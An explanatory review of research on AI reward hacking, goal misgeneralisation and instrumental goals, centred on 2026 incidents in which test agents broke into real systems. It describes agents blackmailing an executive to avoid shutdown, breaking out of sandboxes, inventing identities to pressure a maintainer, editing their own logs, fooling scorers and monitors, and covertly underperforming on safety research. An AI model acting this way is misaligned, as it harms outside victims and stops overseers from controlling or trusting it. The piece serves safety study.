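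Russell and others have also described a robot that would leave its off switch alone because it is uncertain what people want. Suppose it estimates that its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10. If it goes ahead regardless, the plan is worth 2 on average. If the owner knows whether the plan is good and can switch the robot off before it carries out a bad one, the average rises to 6, so the robot does better by leaving the switch alone. This advantage vanishes if the robot becomes certain that it knows best, and it shrinks if the owner often makes mistakes.

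The argument from evolution is a good reason to reject the strong version of spontaneous hostility, and Bostrom and Russell would agree. It is a weaker reason to reject conflict over means, which requires only that an AI has a goal and something is in the way. The claim that AI has no history of selection is only partly true. Language models learn from text written by people, who have the drives LeCun and Zador describe, and reinforcement learning is a kind of selection.

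### How single-minded a machine has to be

Grace doubts that useful AI systems must be like Russell's robot, which would do anything to fetch the coffee. The dangerous kind of agent is a utility maximiser, which assigns a value to every outcome and always takes the action with the highest expected value. Such an agent would seek control over almost anything that might help it achieve the outcomes it values. But no physical system can do all the necessary calculations, so no real agent can fully meet this definition.

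Grace describes a spectrum that begins with a thermostat. A better one might also open and close the windows. A machine near the far end upgrades the house, pays for research and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at the right temperature. She also imagines a robot made of a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without looking for new ways to make it tidier, and nothing in the robot would lead it to guard its off switch.

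Some theorists expect agents to become more like maximisers because inconsistent preferences can lose them money. Someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears and pears to apples might pay a little for each swap and end up with the fruit they started with. Grace agrees that this creates some pressure towards consistency, but nobody knows how strong it is. An agent that tried to fix its preferences might also change one of them and still be inconsistent. Buyers may not want a maximiser either, just as employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

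Grace also questions whether small errors in an AI's values would do great harm. Yudkowsky had argued that leaving out a single value could be disastrous. An AI that didn't understand boredom, for instance, might fill the future with repetitions of one perfect moment. Grace compares this to saying that faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but programs that learn from photographs of faces almost never do. If AI learns values as well as it learns faces, its mistakes may be minor. She makes an exception for an AI that understands what its trainers want and only pretends to share their goals, since its real goal could be almost anything.

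Grace wrote this in August 2022, when she could still imagine most demand being for systems that turn an input into an output, such as image generators. Companies have since used agents for tasks that last for hours, so a world without goal-directed AI is no longer likely. But an agent that finishes a programming job and stops is still far from a maximiser, and how it responds to obstacles depends largely on its training.

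### Good scores for the wrong reasons

Training can produce an unwanted goal even when everyone involved wants a good one. Reward hacking happens when the score that developers use to train an AI doesn't match what they want. In an example mentioned by Kovarik and colleagues, OpenAI trained a program to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a place where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, so it never finished the race.

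An AI can also learn the wrong goal when the score is right. Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, cites an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Both goals led to the same behaviour during training, so they earned the same score. If somebody moves the coin, the agent can run straight past it, still using its skills but for a goal nobody asked for.

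In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for rules that would predict such mistakes. They trained agents in more than 100 sequences of tasks and observed them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features, the ones that stand out most, as one influence on how the agents behaved there.

Models can also pick up unwanted behaviour by imitation. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to copy example answers, which often come from another model called the teacher. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied a version of Google's Gemini trained this way. It tended to be confused about the date and to resort to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario. Removing the examples for some small sets of prompts made no difference, but having another teacher answer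 the same prompts removed both traits. Developers therefore can't rely on deleting examples that look bad, because the trait may come from examples that look harmless.

### Why traits spread

Reinforcement learning makes successful behaviour more common, much as natural selection does. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* applies this idea to motives. Its basic unit is the "cognitive pattern", a computation inside an AI that influences the AI's actions and gains influence when those actions earn reward. Betley (2026) also uses this concept to describe language models in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*.

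Training can therefore reinforce the same motive or let it die out, depending on what the AI is able to do. For example, a model might be motivated to get a high number in the log file where its developers record its scores. If it edits the file but training uses the original score, the edit does nothing to reinforce the motive. If it can't edit the file, its best option may be to do the task well, which raises the real score and leads training to reinforce the motive along with the good work.

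*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes this measurable with the Price equation, which biologists use to track how the average level of a trait changes in a population. When selection is the only cause of change, the equation is:

Δs̄ = Cov(w, s) / w̄

Here *s* is how strongly a response shows the trait, and *w* is the factor by which training changes that response's weight. Bars mark averages, and Δ means change. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses that show more of the trait tend to gain more weight. A trait can therefore spread even if it isn't part of the scoring rule.

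For example, say a model begins 20 per cent of its attempts at programming problems by guessing what the grader checks for. These attempts succeed 60 per cent of the time, and the others 40 per cent. Each round of training doubles the weight of successful attempts. After one round, the model guesses in 22 per cent of its attempts. If the success rates stay the same, that share rises to 49 per cent after ten rounds and 78 per cent after twenty, although nobody rewarded the guessing itself.

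The study illustrated the effect in an artificial setting with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden quality of the action, not on any trait. Traits still became more common if they tended to accompany high rewards and rarer if they tended to accompany low ones.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, presents Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team, which includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, wants to use these measurements to test arguments about training that have mostly been qualitative so far. One of these arguments concerns reward-seeking, which means working out what will earn a high score and doing that. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

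Training in many environments might favor reward-seeking over tricks that work in only one. If a model trains for 1,000 rounds in one environment, a trick that works only there can gain strength in every round. If the rounds are divided evenly among 100 environments, each local trick can gain strength in only ten rounds, but reward-seeking can still do so in all 1,000. *Physics of RL* describes a toy model in which reward-seeking can take over even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the variety needed by about the same factor.

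A model can seek reward without being hostile to people. It may behave well wherever it expects good behaviour to score well, and badly where it doesn't. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that reinforcement learning on long tasks also creates pressure towards power-seeking. If extra computing power or wider access helps with many of the tasks that developers set, a habit of acquiring them will tend to earn reward. This is a better argument for instrumental convergence than counting possible goals, because it starts from what developers train AI to do.

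Selection can also work in people's favour. The same essay suggests that supervised fine-tuning could weaken power-seeking tendencies. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues trained OpenAI models on realistic situations, rewarding traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction. The models improved on dozens of tests of good behaviour, including in areas the training hadn't covered, so good traits can spread beyond the tasks that rewarded them, just as bad ones can. The improvement also persisted when people tried to undermine it.

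Judging which goal a model has learned is harder. A July 2026 study listed on Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page found that reinforcement learning, as developers use it in production, increases reward-seeking. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Schoen says current models mostly seek reward and don't appear to be working towards a lasting secret goal. But he warns that a model with such a goal could behave exactly like one that is only trying to pass a test, and he expects telling the two apart to become the central problem as companies train models on much longer tasks.

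## What AI systems have done when tasks and rules conflict

Researchers can test some of these arguments about motive by giving a model a task, adding a rule that gets in the way, and seeing which it puts first. In 2026 the same conflict arose by accident when models from several companies broke into real computer systems during tests. Experiments can isolate a cause, but their results depend on how much the experimenters arranged. The break-ins are better evidence of what models do because nobody planned them, but it is harder to work out why the models acted as they did.

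### Insecure code and cheating on tests

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. The examples didn't discuss AI or its relations with people. When the researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, it sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. About 20 per cent of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

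Training on the same code produced almost no misalignment when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the code alone didn't cause the problem. One explanation is that the model learned what kind of assistant would slip in flaws without being asked, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a later paper from OpenAI, supports this explanation. It reports a pattern of activity inside misaligned models that also appears when they process the words of morally dubious characters. Training on a few hundred good examples undid most of the misalignment.

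Betley and colleagues didn't intend the effect of the bad examples they chose. Uuk and colleagues doubt that the result shows a model pursuing a wrong goal, because the behaviour might just be inconsistent.

In November 2025, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* reported a similar effect from something closer to ordinary training. Anthropic researchers first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew a model could cheat on. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of misalignment unrelated to this training. When the researchers asked it to work on a program for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the program 12 per cent of the time.

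The researchers taught the model how to cheat and picked tasks that were vulnerable to cheating, but they rewarded it only for passing the tests, as a careless developer might. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This fits the explanation for the insecure code. How a model generalises from a behaviour seems to depend on whether that behaviour counts as wrongdoing in its context.

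### Blackmail at an invented company

Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic set up a much more elaborate scenario for *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). They had 16 models from several companies handle email at an invented firm. The emails revealed that an executive who was having an affair was going to shut the model down that afternoon. The firm's plans also conflicted with the goal in the model's instructions. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

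The researchers had not told the models to blackmail anyone, but they had supplied a threat, a secret and a deadline, and had closed off nearly every other way for the model to protect its goal. When they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, the models almost never blackmailed anyone. Uuk and colleagues point out that a model may have treated the scenario as a puzzle with one solution, and that some models cited the company's interests, not their own survival, as their reason. The experiment shows that models will harm someone to keep pursuing a goal, but we can infer almost nothing from the 96 per cent figure about how often this would happen in a real office.

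Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of those in which it wrote that the situation was a test. It may have behaved better when it suspected that somebody was checking. In the 2026 incidents, however, some models caused harm while writing that nothing around them was real.

### Siding with the grader

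A model may cheat on a test to finish the task or to get a good score, and both motives usually lead to the same behaviour. Højmark and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run and taught each that its grader wanted one thing while its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

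The researchers created the disagreement by instilling the beliefs, and they studied a training run without safety training, so the result doesn't show how far a released model would go. But the preference for the grader grew during the kind of training that companies use, and the researchers didn't create it.

### The test that OpenAI's agents could not pass

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. The agents were meant to work alone, without the internet. Instead, hundreds got online, found each other and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

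OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this partly to the tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on an improvised message board during the incident. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, because the specified flaw doesn't always give an attacker a way in. According to the instructions, any method that didn't use that flaw would fail, so an agent with an impossible task could either give up or break the rules.

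METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, found that the agents were trying to learn how a test was scored so that they could fool the scorer, although at first they appeared to be looking for the answers. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct answers. But they had read a published paper about the test and concluded that a scorer would also check how they got them. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

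About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR looked at 100 that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 per cent mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30 per cent mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Many had several motives, and 66 of the 100 showed some interest in getting access or credentials that the group could share. These figures are rough because an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, classified the motives, and METR had no time to check the classifications in detail. About 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

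The agents' interest in shared access was the part of the incident that came closest to the theory of instrumental goals. OpenAI found that some agents had stopped considering what would help with their own tasks and were collecting whatever access and information might be useful to the others. Many had no clear idea what they would find at Hugging Face. One agent wrote that it had started with an assigned task but had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

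But some agents also volunteered for experiments that could end their run and leave their task unfinished, provided that the other agents learned something. Several reasoned that they had little to lose, because they had already seen the answer in a way they thought would disqualify them. One was reluctant to lose the rest of its run but went ahead, partly out of fairness to the others. This is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive. An agent that valued only its own task would also have had little reason to help strangers with theirs. OpenAI thinks the cooperation probably carried over from training models to work in teams.

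The agents generally knew that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it had no permission, then resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. Even some of those involved would not deceive a person, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

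At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, and METR found that agents had successfully tried this on a small scale in about 7 per cent of the records. In the cases it examined, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid human notice, though it warns that its AI assistants might have missed better-hidden cases.

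OpenAI had not asked for any of this, but it had created the conditions for it. It set impossible tasks, gave some agents enough computing power to run for days, and switched off safeguards that its customers' models have. It later found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software could reduce the models' tendency to attack surrounding systems more than a hundredfold. Training had also contributed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that models had sometimes earned rewards after working around missing or broken tools. One agent, asked to recreate a program, broke in, copied the original and received a high score.

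### Four incidents at Anthropic

The news from OpenAI led Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that three Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations during exercises like OpenAI's, in which they had to retrieve a secret from an invented target. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The company called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because the models had reason to think that everything they could reach was part of the exercise.

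By September Anthropic had changed its mind, after finding a fourth incident, from January 2026, and examining the first three more closely. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, which means reading evidence in whatever way allows the work to continue, and for recklessness, a readiness to continue a task even when that could do harm. It still found no sign of a goal beyond the task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to escape oversight.

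Claude Mythos 5 worried the company most. To get into its invented target, it published a malicious software package in a public library. It even looked for money to pay for a phone number so that it could open the account it needed. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it then decided that the internet was a simulation.

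Anthropic tested whether this was an honest mistake. It showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and they classified 79 per cent of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident itself, the model clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1 per cent of its steps. Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model committed to the plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then wrote that the target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before.

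Mythos 5 did respond to plain statements. When Anthropic added a line saying that the system was live on the public internet, the model never used its original route, although it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays. A reminder of which systems it was allowed to touch stopped it 90 per cent of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but only 40 per cent if it came three steps earlier, because the model's own activity since then had weakened the reminder's effect.

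Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its invented target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it had agreed to take part. More evidence that the company was real made no difference in replays, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which the model touched the company's systems from about 69 to 23 per cent. An explicit prohibition from the person in charge cut it to zero.

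The third model, an internal research model, lost its target when the test environment automatically switched the target off. It investigated whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and broke into several nearby systems. Then it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. In July Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism, but when Anthropic later replayed the same moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time.

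How reassuring that is depends on whether the model's later decisions would be independent of its earlier ones. If the model had a separate 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten steps, it would have stopped within 100 steps about 43 per cent of the time and within 400 steps about 90 per cent. If it tended to repeat its first decision, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

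Another replay gives better evidence of motive. Anthropic told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault had made it impossible. In every run, the model then quit within four steps of finding that its target was gone. When Anthropic offered this choice later, while the model was investigating the internet, it quit within ten steps 40 per cent of the time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the fourth incident, had tried to end its exercise unprompted after accidentally making its target unreachable, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times, and in the meantime it broke into somebody else's machine.

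### False identities

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them into approving the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Unlike some OpenAI agents, which had stopped short of misleading a stranger by email, this agent did not hold back from deception.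 AISI can't say how far it understood that the people were real.

AISI describes the deception as a by-product of the task. The agent was trying to get the code approved, and lying was one way to get past a person who stood in the way. The institute had also made such behaviour easier by deliberately leaving the internet open, switching off the filters that block dangerous hacking, and not telling the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt suggested that nothing within the rules would work. But in others, the agent went outside the exercise even though it had everything it needed to solve it properly, so an apparently impossible task can't be the whole explanation.

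### Too much persistence, or a search for power

One interpretation of these incidents is that the models put finishing the task above everything else. They had learned that persistence was rewarded, so they kept trying after a sensible person would have stopped, and they treated rules and other people's property as obstacles. Nearly everything they did served the assigned exercise or the score they expected for it. If so, better tasks, clearer limits and a way to give up would prevent most such incidents.

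The other reading is that instrumental goals appeared much as Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted. Agents merely trying to pass a test sought credentials, computing power and allies, and some deceived people.

These readings overlap more than their supporters tend to admit. The theory of instrumental convergence doesn't require an unusual final goal, and even "finish this test" can give an agent a reason to seek access. The incidents therefore support the theory, at least on acquiring resources. They support it much less on self-preservation, since some agents sacrificed their own runs. They don't show whether the search for access ends with the task or has become a habit, or even a goal, that a model carries from one task to the next. Several tests could help answer that question.

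| Test | If the model only wants to finish | If it wants access or power more generally | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent give up without penalty | It gives up | It goes on collecting access | Anthropic's research model quit every time at one point and 40 per cent of the time at another |
| Tell it that its answer has earned full marks | It stops | It keeps or extends its access | OpenAI's agents went on after finding the answers, but thought the scorer wanted more |
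| Shut it down after it has finished | It allows the shutdown | It resists | Three models complied in Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment |
| Give it a new task for which the extra access is useless | It leaves the access alone | It uses or protects it | These incidents provide no clear case |

The evidence slightly favours the first reading. Anthropic's replays used a single model, and quitting is weak evidence about a system that wants power but expects a better chance later. The second test would be especially useful for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI has encrypted that model and restricted access to it, so METR could not question it or run the test again.

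People may also see more strategy in these records than was there. Uuk and colleagues cite a comparison between research on AI scheming and the ape language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers read too much into the animals' signs. Readers could make the same mistake with written reasoning that mentions a "swarm" or a "collective", because models learn such words from human writing, including science fiction. This concern applies less to the break-ins, which had real victims regardless of how the agents described themselves.

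The difference between the readings hardly matters to those victims, but it affects what developers should expect next. An agent that oversteps only when it gets stuck is dangerous on hard or faulty tasks. An agent that has learned to collect access whenever it can would be dangerous on easy tasks too, and giving it a way to quit wouldn't help.

### Newer models

Anthropic built simulations of the incidents to compare its models. In 150 runs of an exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful 82 per cent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so 31 and 33 per cent of the time, respectively. The AI that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than those in ordinary use. In every harmful run, the model wrote that at least part of the situation was fake. This was true, so its behaviour is harder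 to hold against it than in the real incidents.

Another simulation copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's eight ordinary models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did in 38 per cent of runs. This result agrees with the November 2025 experiment and suggests that removing opportunities to cheat from training may also prevent worse behaviour elsewhere.

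The improvement continued with Mythos 5.2. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, it used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). But it also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) describes a British government test in which an early version considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model behaving better when it suspects a test, and nobody knows how much.

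Biased reasoning can also mislead the monitors meant to catch it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning and gave the monitor only the model's actions, it flagged about 50 per cent of them.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra broke its instructions by doing less than people asked. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched programming tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16 per cent when OpenAI presented it as research on making AI more capable. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

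A drive to finish tasks can't explain this behavior. It doesn't look like a bid for power either, because the weaker work was associated with ethical doubts about the research, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI says that openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, but the model hid its refusal and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but the company hasn't found the exact cause. A model that secretly decides which safety research deserves its full effort could do harm even with good intentions.

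### How strong the experimental evidence is

Uuk and colleagues have made the most systematic assessment of the research on loss of control. Their October 2026 review covers 19 studies and eight properties that could help an AI escape human control: agency, autonomous replication, learning the wrong goal, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, strategic deception and awareness of its own situation. Three of the reviewers independently scored each study on whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, covered all of that property, and produced results that would hold outside the experiment.

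They rate the evidence for loss of control overall as "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of a disaster. Six of the eight properties got the same rating. Strategic deception has the broadest support, with seven assessments, and is the only property that would keep at least this rating under stricter scoring. The evidence on reward hacking comes from two studies. In one of them, models that had practised on tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on later rewrote their own reward, though in fewer than 1 per cent of trials.

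The studies' main weakness was realism. None got the top score for whether its results would hold in the real world. The experiments on self-preservation, for instance, relied on staged crises that made the threat to the model obvious. For the most dangerous abilities, researchers may never be able to get the top score responsibly, because a realistic test would put people at risk.

The review covers only models released up to mid-2025, and some parts have held up better than others. It rates models' awareness of their own situation as "weakly implausible", which is hard to defend now that a model suspects it is being tested in 96 per cent of cases. It also leaves out all the incidents of 2026. Those would have rated poorly as experiments, because nobody controlled the conditions and the companies investigated themselves, with only limited outside help so far. But they involved real systems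 and real people, unlike any of the 19 studies.
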